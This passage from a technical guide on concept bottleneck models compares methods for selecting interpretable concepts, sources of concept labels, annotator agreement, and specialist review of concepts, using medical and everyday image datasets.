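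The units most active in the blind spots become candidates. AnyBottle drops those that appear in fewer than three of the images and shortlists 30, preferring units that are strongly active in many images. It scores each shortlisted unit j by

s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖₂ / (‖c_j‖₂ + ε)

where c_j contains the unit's values for all images and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The unit with the highest score joins the set. AnyBottle then retrains a linear label predictor and starts the next round.

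Because of the denominator, a yes-or-no concept that is present in 90% of images scores only a third as high as its negation, although both contain the same information. This matters little for autoencoder units, which are mostly zero, but anyone applying the formula to expert concepts should first subtract each concept's mean.

The search stops when one of the following is true:

- No candidate survives the filters, or every score is below a minimum.
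- Validation accuracy is within a set tolerance of the teacher's.
- Neither validation accuracy nor explained variance, 1 − var(R)/var(Y_T), has improved for a set number of rounds.
- The search has reached its limit on rounds.

AnyBottle returns the set from the round with the best validation accuracy. If explained variance levels off far below 1, the candidate pool probably lacks something that the teacher uses, and more rounds will not help.

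Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on six image datasets. The table compares it with a version that adds units at random. Each gap is the concept model's balanced accuracy minus its teacher's.

| Dataset | Classes | AnyBottle, concepts | Gap to teacher, points | Random choice, concepts | Gap to teacher, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Imagenette) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
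| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC-7) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, random choice matched the teacher almost as well as careful selection but needed 1.4 to 5.4 times as many concepts. On skin lesions, careful selection made the model much more accurate but did not shorten the list.

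A list of 447 concepts for seven kinds of lesion is far too long for a dermatologist to review. The first 135 concepts gave 90% of the model's final accuracy, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. Using a general CLIP model as the backbone probably contributed as well. Mechanistic CBM, which took its concepts from a network trained on skin lesions, used 47 concepts and scored 5.3 points below its own black-box model in balanced accuracy.

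The candidate pool mattered more than the selection rule. With an autoencoder trained only on general web images, AnyBottle scored 12.4 points below the teacher on skin lesions. Training the autoencoder further, so that its reconstructions preserved the teacher's predictions, reduced the gap to 2.2 points.

AnyBottle needs few concepts partly because it uses graded scores. On everyday objects, a yes-or-no version needed 90 concepts instead of 34 to reach about the same accuracy. A builder who plans to use yes-or-no concepts should select them using yes-or-no values.

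AnyBottle also copies its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher relies on a ruler beside the lesion, a unit that responds to rulers will reduce the residual, and the search will add it. On skin lesions, AnyBottle selected a unit that its naming program described as "thin dark body hairs on pale skin".

### BC-LLM

A selection rule can only choose concepts that are in the candidate pool. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets a language model propose new concepts during the search. Its method, BC-LLM, keeps a set of K concepts and tries to replace them one at a time.

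The language model first writes short descriptions of every image, such as "red head". In each step, BC-LLM drops one concept and splits the training images into halves A and B. A regression on half A finds the descriptions that best predict the label alongside the remaining concepts. The language model turns these into ten candidate questions and answers them for every image. BC-LLM picks one candidate, with better ones more likely, and compares the new set S′ with the current set S on half B. In the version with a single candidate, it accepts the replacement with probability

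min{1, p(y_B | y_A, S′) / p(y_B | y_A, S)}

Here p(y_B | y_A, S) is the probability that a logistic regression on the concepts in S assigns to the labels in half B after being fitted to the labels in half A. With ten candidates, the ratio also accounts for the alternatives.

The single-candidate version always accepts a better set in place of the current one, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse one. If S′ lowers the average log-probability (natural log) of the correct label by 0.01, BC-LLM accepts it 37% of the time with 100 images in half B, but almost never with 1,000. Accepting some worse sets helps the search escape dead ends. It also shows which concepts are indistinguishable given the data, because they keep replacing each other.

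Feng and colleagues prove that the search favours the sets of concepts that predict best as the amount of data grows, even if the language model's proposals reflect a poor prior. The proof assumes that the search runs indefinitely, but their experiments used five passes over the concepts.

BC-LLM was tested on 37 small tasks made from CUB, each requiring a model to tell apart the species in one bird family. The models used 4 to 10 concepts each. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, was not told that the labels were bird species.

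| Model | Accuracy | Interval | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 61.4–74.7% | 0.874 |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 66.4% | 61.3–71.6% | 0.853 |
| CUB's 312 human-labelled attributes | 65.8% | 59.1–72.5% | 0.835 |
| Language model proposes once | 64.0% | 57.3–70.7% | 0.810 |
| 370 concepts from LF-CBM | 55.5% | 48.8–62.3% | 0.759 |
| Language model adds concepts after seeing errors | 53.8% | 46.3–61.4% | 0.722 |

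The intervals of the top four models overlap heavily, so the results don't establish that BC-LLM is more accurate than a single round of proposals. BC-LLM also averages its predictions over as many as 20 concept sets, while the other concept models each use one. Averaging usually improves predictions, but it gives the reader more concepts to check. The clearest result is that a few concepts chosen for the task did much better than a ready-made list of 370.

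With 1,000 images, five concepts and five passes, BC-LLM sends the language model about 25,000 queries, each covering ten candidates for one image. Labelling a fixed pool of 250 concepts in the same batches would take the same number of queries, so BC-LLM saves queries only when the alternative is a larger pool.

BC-LLM also works on text. In a simulation with clinical notes, Feng and colleagues generated the outcome from five known concepts. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that received the true concepts. They then added four concepts from clinical notes to a hospital's model of readmission after heart failure. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 (interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for the other models.

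### Selecting concepts for each image

Information pursuit chooses a separate short list of concepts for each image, much as a doctor checks only some signs in each patient. At each step, it selects the concept with the highest mutual information with the label, given the values of the concepts already selected. It stops when the diagnosis is certain enough.

Standard information pursuit treats every detected answer as true, so a correct diagnosis can rest on a wrong concept. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) allows for detector errors by letting detectors abstain instead of returning "present" or "absent". A detector abstains when its score varies too much over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. On breast ultrasound, this reduced the share of wrong answers from 23.3% to 9.6%, but the detectors returned an answer only 60% of the time. On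 knee X-rays, the share fell from 6.8% to 2.4%, and the detectors returned an answer 80% of the time.

ReCAP chooses questions that separate cases with different diagnoses. After a history of answers H, the amount left to separate is

R(H) = p(H)² G(H), where G(H) = 1 − Σ p(y | H)²

The sum runs over the diagnoses y. p(H) is the probability of getting these answers, and G(H) is the chance that two random cases with these answers have different diagnoses. The expected gain from asking about concept m is

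Δ(m | H) = p(H)² [G(H) − Σ p(a | m, H)³ G(H, m = a)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, including an abstention. The probability is cubed because the current image has to give answer a, and so do both cases in the pair. Two small networks estimate the probabilities of the answers and the diagnoses from what the detectors report, so the gain reflects detected values. ReCAP asks about the concept with the highest gain and stops when G(H) falls below a tolerance or it reaches a limit on questions. It then prunes the explanation by removing concepts that barely affect the probabilities and do not change the diagnosis.

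Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested ReCAP on five medical datasets with 4 to 29 concepts. The strongest baseline was an information pursuit model. Among correct diagnoses, 9.6% of ReCAP's explanations contained at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1% of the baseline's. ReCAP also used fewer concepts per explanation (2.0 on average, compared with 4.7) and was more accurate (85.8%, compared with 83.8%). The next table gives the share of all test images whose explanation contained no wrong concept.

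| Dataset | Information pursuit | ReCAP before pruning | ReCAP after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 61.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 47.1% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Skin lesions | 55.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% |
| Knee X-rays | 70.0% | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Blood cells | 92.5% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Average | 65.4% | 79.5% | 84.7% |

Pruning accounts for about a quarter of the average gain. On skin lesions, it accounts for most of the gain, though that test set has only about 40 images. A pruned concept no longer appears in the explanation, but its answer may still have influenced which questions came next.

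Much of the rest probably comes from abstaining and from asking fewer questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, two answers are both right 90% of the time, and five are all right 77% of the time. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues ran a simulation in which every concept had the same error rate. When ReCAP and information gain asked the same number of questions, the reliability of their explanations differed by at most 0.8 points. In real data, some concepts are harder to detect than others, so the selection rule can help by avoiding those.

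ReCAP shortens what a person reads about each image, but the builder still has to label every concept on the list because ReCAP may query any of them. Counting how often it queries each concept can identify ones to drop.

### A pair of concepts that greedy selection misses

Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two signs, P and Q, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A third sign, R, agrees with the label 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to P and Q. The best pair is P and Q, which together determine the label.

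| Concept asked first | Information gain | ReCAP's gain |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 0 bits | 0.375 |
| R | 0.119 bits | 0.395 |
| A coin flip | 0 bits | 0.375 |

G starts at 0.5. Knowing P leaves the label at fifty-fifty, so G stays at 0.5 and ReCAP's gain is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.375. Knowing R reduces G to 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42, and the gain is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5³ × 0.42 = 0.395. Both rules therefore choose R. After that, P and Q still look no better than chance, so a search limited to two concepts reaches only 70% accuracy, although 100% was possible.

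Nahiduzzaman and colleagues write that ReCAP's objective gives credit to complementary concepts like P and Q. In their main simulation, ReCAP selected such a pair first and was 79.9% accurate after two questions, compared with 69.8% for information gain. But all the other useful signs in that simulation were rare, and ReCAP's gain rewards any question that splits the cases evenly. Without detector or label errors, a sign that occurs in 17.5% of cases and always means disease has a gain of 0.23, well below that of a coin flip.

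Their further tests support this explanation. When the pair was pure noise, ReCAP still queried one of its members first, and after two queries it was 23.5 points less accurate than information gain. When the weak signs were as common as P and Q, ReCAP queried the weak signs before the pair and was 8 to 10 points less accurate than information gain.

ReCAP's objective is submodular in a sense that covers questions chosen based on earlier answers, so greedy selection with exact probabilities reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. On the knee X-rays, ReCAP reached at least 98.9% of the best value. These percentages are weak evidence of good diagnoses. In the example, two coin flips reach 94% of the best value for two questions, and R followed by P reaches 95% with an accuracy of only 70%.

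The other methods also miss the pair. A linear regression gives P and Q no weight, and LaBo's discriminability score is lowest for concepts that, like P and Q, fit both classes equally. Neither concept correlates with the residual in AnyBottle's search. BC-LLM's logistic regression cannot represent the rule when P and Q are separate concepts.

Backward elimination finds the pair P and Q. The builder trains boosted trees or a small neural network on all the candidates, then repeatedly removes the concept whose removal lowers accuracy least. Removing R doesn't lower accuracy, while removing P lowers it from 100% to 70%. This method works for dozens of candidates but needs too much data for thousands. The builder can instead add "exactly one of P and Q" as a candidate. Because 48 concepts form 1,128 pairs, it makes sense to ask the experts which concepts they interpret together.

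### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression | Scores for every candidate | One list, with its length set by the penalty | First attempt with up to a few hundred candidates |
| LaBo | Phrases for each class, and a CLIP model that covers the domain | A fixed number of concepts per class | Few labelled images |
| AnyBottle | A good black-box model and an autoencoder that fits the domain | One list, with broadly useful concepts first | Thousands of unnamed candidates |
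| BC-LLM | A language model that can label the images reliably | Several lists of about 4 to 10 concepts | No adequate pool, but differences that words can describe |
| ReCAP | Trained detectors for every concept, with uncertainty estimates | A short list for each image | A settled concept set, with a person reading each explanation |
| Backward elimination | Enough images to train a nonlinear predictor on all candidates | One list | Dozens of candidates that may work in combination |

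For most expert lists, it is sensible to run sparse regression with a group penalty first, then backward elimination on the few dozen concepts that remain. It is important to add likely combinations of concepts to the candidates before the regression, because it may otherwise discard both concepts in a useful pair.

A builder should repeat the selection on random subsets of the training images. Concepts that appear in most runs are safer choices than those that appear once. Near-duplicates can replace each other from run to run, so they should be counted together. The builder should also compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size from the same pool. If the random sets predict the label equally well, accuracy is no reason to prefer the chosen concepts.

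## Labelling images with the chosen concepts

The scores used to select concepts are too rough to train the final detectors, so a newly chosen concept needs labels that record whether it is present in each training image. Poor labels can make a visible concept look undetectable, because they lower the measured AUC and also make the detector itself worse. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped 10% to 40% of the training concept labels at random. This reduced both label accuracy and concept AUC in standard CBMs, but a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels prevented much of the damage. Real errors are rarely random. For example, if an annotator always misses faint signs, the detector learns to miss them too.

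### Where labels can come from

| Source | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | About 28 hours for 20 concepts in 1,000 images, at five seconds per judgement | Disagreement over loosely defined signs |
| Crowd workers | A small payment per judgement, plus written definitions | Confusing similar attributes, guessing at hidden parts |
| Clinical reports | Little per image once a program extracts the findings | Findings that the report omits |
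| CLIP scores | One pass of the network per image | High scores for things that are merely associated with the image |
| Object detectors | A search of every image for every concept | False matches and misses on unfamiliar images |
| Multimodal language models | About $0.14 per concept for 1,000 images, in the pipeline of De Santis and colleagues | Missed or invented signs, different answers on a second run |

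Specialists, whose labels are the usual standard of comparison, often disagree. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists judge the same 200 close-up skin images, about half of them melanomas. Agreement, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, was 0.55 for shiny white streaks, 0.35 for a blue-white veil and 0.05 for structureless brown areas. Two of the five had less than five years' experience with such images, which may have lowered agreement. Even so, a detector trained on one dermatologist's labels for blue-white veil would partly learn that person's labelling habits.

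Kappa can be hard to interpret when nearly all images get the same answer. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, observers examined tissue samples for hyperchromatism (unusually dark cell nuclei). They agreed completely on 91% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.33. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.94. For training a detector, a more useful measure is how often a second annotator confirms a "present" label. In the earlier example, two annotators each mark 5% of the images and agree on 94%. Each confirms only 40% of the other's "present" labels, and the kappa of 0.37 reflects this problem better than the AC1 of about 0.93.

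Annotators without specialist training label some concepts well and others no better than chance. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 images from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 attributes labelled by a commercial company. They disagreed on eyeglasses in three images and on high cheekbones in 512, and reached 95% agreement on only 12 attributes.

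The researchers then checked the company's labels for those 12 attributes and found that 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong, but only 0.4% of the "not bald" labels were. More than half of the "necklace" labels were wrong, possibly because the company had seen whole photographs while the checkers saw only cropped faces. Annotators should therefore see exactly the image that the model will receive. Written definitions also help, since all three disagreements about eyeglasses were about glasses pushed up onto the head.

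Human annotators also overlook attributes. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) estimates that they had probably missed hair colour in 14% of the 395 images it examined for that attribute.

Clinical reports can supply labels for many more scans than specialists could label by hand. Wu and colleagues trained a model on CT scans paired with reports and used it to label findings without further training. The average AUC was 0.75 for 18 chest findings and 0.68 for nine outcomes of abdominal injury. The model did best on widespread changes such as consolidation, where its score also rose with the volume of affected lung (correlation 0.58). This correlation was only 0.17 for lung nodules, so report-based labels are a poor choice for small lesions.

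CLIP scores are riskier as concept labels for medical images than for everyday photographs. On breast ultrasound, Harmanani and colleagues report a diagnostic AUC of 0.60 for LF-CBM, which gets its labels from CLIP, and 0.85 for a CBM trained on expert labels. The two models also use different concept lists, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

### Machine labels compared with human labels

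In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026, first released in 2025), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tested three machine sources of labels on concept lists that were already labelled, from CelebA, CUB and Shapes3d (also called 3dshapes). Shapes3d has 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

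| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (small multimodal model) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

A recall of 0.5 is about what guessing gives on CelebA and CUB. The poor results on Shapes3d are surprising, since its concepts are as simple as "red floor". Debole and colleagues suspect that Shapes3d's drawings differ too much from the images the models were trained on.

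The CUB scores look too high. Against the same species-level reference labels, the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph would score roughly 0.73 and 0.78, well below Grounding DINO's scores. Information about the species probably helped the machine labellers, since LLaVA-Phi3's prompt template includes the image's class and the original VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO class by class.

Some apparent machine errors on CelebA are errors in the reference labels, which *MAAD-Face* (2020) found to be about 85% correct. Of the three datasets, only Shapes3d has exact labels, and none has labels from specialists.

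Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine labels. On Shapes3d, where the task was to find a red pill-shaped object, LF-CBM predicted the label almost perfectly (F1 of 0.96), but its concept score was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for a CBM trained on the true concept labels. Debole and colleagues call this score an AUC, but several values are far below 0.5, which is what guessing would score if they were areas under a ROC curve. They look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.14 on this dataset.

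The study also measured three aspects of concept quality:

- **Leakage** is how much better the detected concepts predict the label than the true ones do, averaged over concept subsets of increasing size.
- **Disentanglement** is high when each score contains information about only one true concept.
- **Impurity** is high when the scores are related to one another in ways that the true concepts are not.

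Across the study's 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Only the leakage results support the abstract's conclusion that concept accuracy and concept quality are "not strongly correlated". On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's labels had the most accurate concepts of the machine-labelled models, but also the most leakage (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the CBM trained on human labels). Better labels therefore make concept scores cleaner, but the builder still has to test for leakage.

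### Multimodal models of 2026

LLaVA-Phi3 is small and old, and newer models agree with people much better on everyday content. In *KnowVis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to checklist questions about generated images matched human answers with a kappa of 0.82, and GPT 5.5 reached 0.71. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports 0.71 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for the open model Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.85 between two people.

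Fine visual details remain harder for models to label. *3D-DefectBench* (2026) compared models' labels for specific defects in generated 3D objects with expert labels. The best model's Matthews correlation with the expert labels was 0.30 for shape defects and 0.41 for texture defects, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most medical tests of recent models cover diagnoses or overall ratings rather than single concepts. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), four models chose the right BI-RADS category for 31% to 45% of standard mammograms, while three radiologists did so for 57% to 67%. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched an individual dermatologist on the two strictest measures of agreement and fell several points short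 on the other two. Models can also get individual signs wrong. In a case study in *DermoGPT* (2026), one model's description of a lesion missed 14 of the 18 statements in the reference description and added inflammation not mentioned there.

The same model can also give different labels on a second run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa in *KnowVis* fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when the researchers repeated the test with the same settings. In *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026), the run that produced the published labels gave 8 of 38 items a different class from the validation run, and kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.32. A builder should therefore check the labels that will be used in training rather than those from a pilot run.

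### Spreading a few expert labels with VH-CBM

Experts can label a small share of the images, and a statistical model can label the rest. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concepts Worth Having* with a method called VH-CBM. They argue that CLIP may be wrong about whether a phrase fits an image but still places similar images close together, so an expert's label for one image helps predict the labels of its neighbours.

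1. A frozen encoder, either CLIP or the image-only network DINOv3, turns every image into a vector z.
2. An expert labels all the concepts in 40 randomly chosen images.
3. For each concept, a Gaussian process learns to predict the expert's labels from the vectors. It returns a score and an uncertainty for any image.
4. The expert adds labels in five rounds, and the Gaussian processes are fitted again after each round.
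5. A linear label predictor learns from the concept scores of all the training images.

A Gaussian process gives labelled images more influence the closer they are to the new image. VH-CBM measures closeness by

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. At a distance of ρ, closeness is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1%. An image far from all the labelled ones therefore gets a score near the average and a high uncertainty.

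VH-CBM uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the expert labels, but it picks the images at random. In each round, it draws 95 images and ranks every image–concept pair by uncertainty. The expert then labels the most uncertain pairs, up to the number needed to label 60 images completely. On CelebA, with 39 concepts, that means 2,340 of the 3,705 pairs.

After five rounds, the labels are equivalent to 340 fully labelled images. This is about 1% of the training images for Shapes3d and CelebA, but on CelebA it requires 13,260 judgements, which take 18 hours at five seconds each. The table gives the average concept AUC when VH-CBM uses CLIP.

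| Dataset | Share labelled | VH-CBM | Ordinary CBM, same share | Best machine-labelled CBM | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A few hundred human-labelled images clearly beat machine labels on the first three datasets. The last two rows provide little evidence about clinical signs or visible bird parts, because the "concepts" in Derma are seven diagnoses of skin lesions and the labels in CUB describe species rather than photographs.

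VH-CBM's scores are also well calibrated, meaning a concept with a score of 0.7 is present about 70% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the ordinary CBMs. That comparison is doubtful, because the fully labelled CBM got almost every concept right on Shapes3d and still had an error of 0.38, which suggests its scores were not meant as probabilities. A logistic regression on the same CLIP vectors is a fairer comparison, and its error was 0.02 on Shapes3d, 0.07 on Derma and 0.28 on CelebA.

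With DINOv3 vectors, logistic regression detected the concepts in CelebA and Derma at least as well as VH-CBM, so it makes sense to try logistic regression first. Choosing uncertain concepts to label had no consistent benefit. Compared with labelling 60 random images completely, it raised the average concept F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP but lowered it by up to 0.04 with DINOv3. It also requires the expert to open as many as 95 images per round instead of 60.

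### A procedure for checking labels

A builder can decide where each concept's labels should come from by having specialists label a small sample twice.

1. Write a short definition of each concept, with borderline cases, and allow the answer "cannot tell".
2. Have two specialists independently label about 200 random images without seeing the diagnosis.
3. Calculate their kappa for each concept, and how often each confirms the other's "present" labels.
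4. Compare the machine labels with each specialist's labels, and average the two kappas.
5. Keep the machine labels, have people relabel the concept, or drop it.

The numbers in this example are invented. The third column counts images that only one of the two specialists marked.

| Concept | Both say present | Only one does | Specialists' kappa | Machine's kappa | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
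| Irregular border | 70 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.74 | Keep the machine labels |
| Blue-white veil | 24 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.35 | Relabel by specialists |
| Irregular blotches | 30 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | Rewrite the definition and test again |
| Structureless brown areas | 10 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Drop, unless a new definition helps |
| Ulceration | 3 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.50 | Find more examples before deciding |

Interpreting the machine's kappa requires comparing it with the kappa between specialists. For irregular blotches, the machine agrees with the specialists about as well as they agree with each other, but neither set of labels is reliable enough to train on. For the blue-white veil, the specialists agree well with each other but the machine does not agree well with them, so more expert labels are worth paying for. The specialists could label a few hundred more images, and a logistic regression or VH-CBM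 could extend those labels to the remaining images.

The specialists' kappa for ulceration has a margin of error of about 0.35 because so few images show ulceration. The builder should look for more cases, for example among images the machine marks as ulcerated. The builder should also include some images the machine marks as clear, to find the cases it misses.

If several specialists label the same images, the builder can check whether the machine's agreement with each specialist falls within the range of agreement between specialists. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this check with four annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

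*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that also works when different people label different images. It replaces one of at least three human labels per image with the machine's label and measures how agreement changes. By default, the machine passes if disagreement is shown to grow by less than a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.50, agreement must be reliably above 0.45 with the machine included.

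About 100 items are often enough for the test, but Omar and colleagues advise against it when human agreement is below 0.2. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. A builder who tries several prompts should choose one using separate images before running the test.

The double-labelled images should be kept out of training because they are the best test set for the new detectors. If a detector still scores poorly on labels the specialists agree on, the labels are unlikely to be the main problem, and the builder should check the images or the backbone.

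## Deciding with experts which concepts to keep and what to do about the rest

A specialist may refuse to accept a concept as a reason for a diagnosis even if it predicts the label, is easy to detect and has reliable annotations. Specialists should therefore review the selected concepts before the builder trains the final model. The concepts they approve often don't capture everything a black-box model uses, because some of that information may have no name they would accept.

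### Reviewing each concept

The specialist needs to see what a detector responds to, not only the concept's name. For each concept, the builder picks held-out images that have it and images that lack it. Some should lie close to the detector's threshold, because the highest-scoring images alone can make a muddled concept look clear. The specialist first describes the difference between the two groups without seeing the name, then answers three questions:

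- Can you recognise this concept in a new image?
- Would you give it as a reason for the diagnosis?
- Could something other than the disease produce it, such as the scanner, the clinic or the patient's skin tone?

The builder can check the expert's answer about whether they can recognize the concept by showing them 20 new images, each with a 50% chance of having it. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

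| Recognisable | A reason for the diagnosis | Possible shortcut | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep it, under the specialist's own term |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep it if it still predicts the label within each clinic or scanner type |
| Yes | No | No | Test it on images from another hospital before deciding |
| Yes | No | Yes | Remove it and measure accuracy on images without the shortcut |
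| No | – | – | Split or redefine it and test again, or drop it |

People can spot obvious shortcuts quickly. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained nine models in which one class had a built-in shortcut. In one, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. Thirty machine learning researchers and practitioners saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed the ones that seemed out of place, which took 34 seconds per model on average. On test images without the shortcut, this raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, and retraining on images without the shortcut raised it to 82.4%. Medical shortcuts are rarely this obvious, so reviewers should see images as well as concept names.

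Specialists can also improve a list by merging concepts. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), a radiologist marked the useful phrases in 100 reports. This gave 28 concepts, including near-duplicates such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The model's highest-scoring concept captured 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. After the radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six, the highest-scoring concept captured 97.1%.

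Part of this jump would happen even if the detectors got no better, because an X-ray with two recorded concepts can score at most half when only one guess counts, and merging leaves fewer such X-rays. Half the X-rays were healthy, and most of those probably share the concept "unremarkable", which would also make a high score easier to reach. The 97.1% may include training images too, since it is reported for all 2,374 X-rays. Still, merging synonyms takes a radiologist little time and gives each detector more examples, so it makes sense to do it before labeling images.

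### Offering a choice of concept sets

Several concept sets often predict the label about equally well, and the one that a selection method returns may not be the one a specialist would choose. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore offer several sets:

1. Draw a large number of CBMs at random, favouring those that fit the data well.
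2. Discard every model below a chosen accuracy.
3. Start with one of the remaining concept sets, then repeatedly add the set that differs most from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.
4. If the specialist accepts only one concept, fix it and search for others that work well with it.

With P as the sets already chosen and C as all the accurate ones, step 3 adds

argmax over c in C of [min over p in P of D(c, p)]

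where D can be the number of cases on which two sets give different concept values.

Brown and colleagues first tried this on artificial data that any of seven sets of three concepts could classify. Their 20 proposals included six of the seven sets. When they instead grouped similar proposals and took one from the middle of each group, they found only one of the seven.

They then used patient records from the MIMIC-III hospital database, with readings of five vital signs at 2,252 points in time. They defined five concepts, each recording whether one vital sign had crossed a danger threshold, and labelled a case urgent if at least two had. Among 20 proposed concepts, the method recovered four of the five and missed blood pressure. When they fixed the concept for breathing rate, the method found only one or two of the other four.

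This is a much easier problem than finding concepts in images, because each concept depended on a single number and the concepts determined the label exactly. No specialist took part. Offering specialists a choice is still useful, and it doesn't require the same search. A builder who repeats the selection on random subsets of the training images already has several lists of concepts, and can show the specialists every list whose accuracy is close to the best.

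### Expert concepts on chest X-rays

The most accurate CBM on birds took its concepts from inside a trained network, but an expert's list did better in a comparison on chest X-rays. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* introduced XpertXAI, a CBM that uses 17 concepts a radiologist supplied in about 20 minutes. The researchers compared it with XCBs, a CBM that learns concepts from radiology reports without an expert. They used 35,893 X-rays with reports, a tenth of them for testing, and six labels, including lung cancer, pneumonia and "healthy". The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall.

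| Model | F1 for the label | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI with a decision tree | 0.861 | 0.823 |
| XpertXAI with a support vector machine | 0.738 | not reported |
| XpertXAI with a neural network | 0.678 | not reported |
| XCBs | 0.792 | 0.703 |
| Black-box model | 0.631 | none |

A radiologist also rated the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 of them with cancer, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI got the top rating for every healthy X-ray and for most X-rays with cancer. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on X-rays with cancer but did worse on healthy ones, where they named findings that were not present.

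The case for expert concepts is good here, but not as strong as these numbers make it look. XpertXAI beats XCBs at predicting the label only when it uses a decision tree. The paper's text gives concept scores of 0.842 and 0.799, which differ from those in its table and would cut the lead from 12 points to four. The researchers scored both models on the radiologist's own phrases, so a valid finding outside that list could not raise XCBs' score. They also counted five concepts per image for XCBs and two for XpertXAI, and a longer list usually contains more false positives. The rater appears to be the radiologist who chose the concepts.

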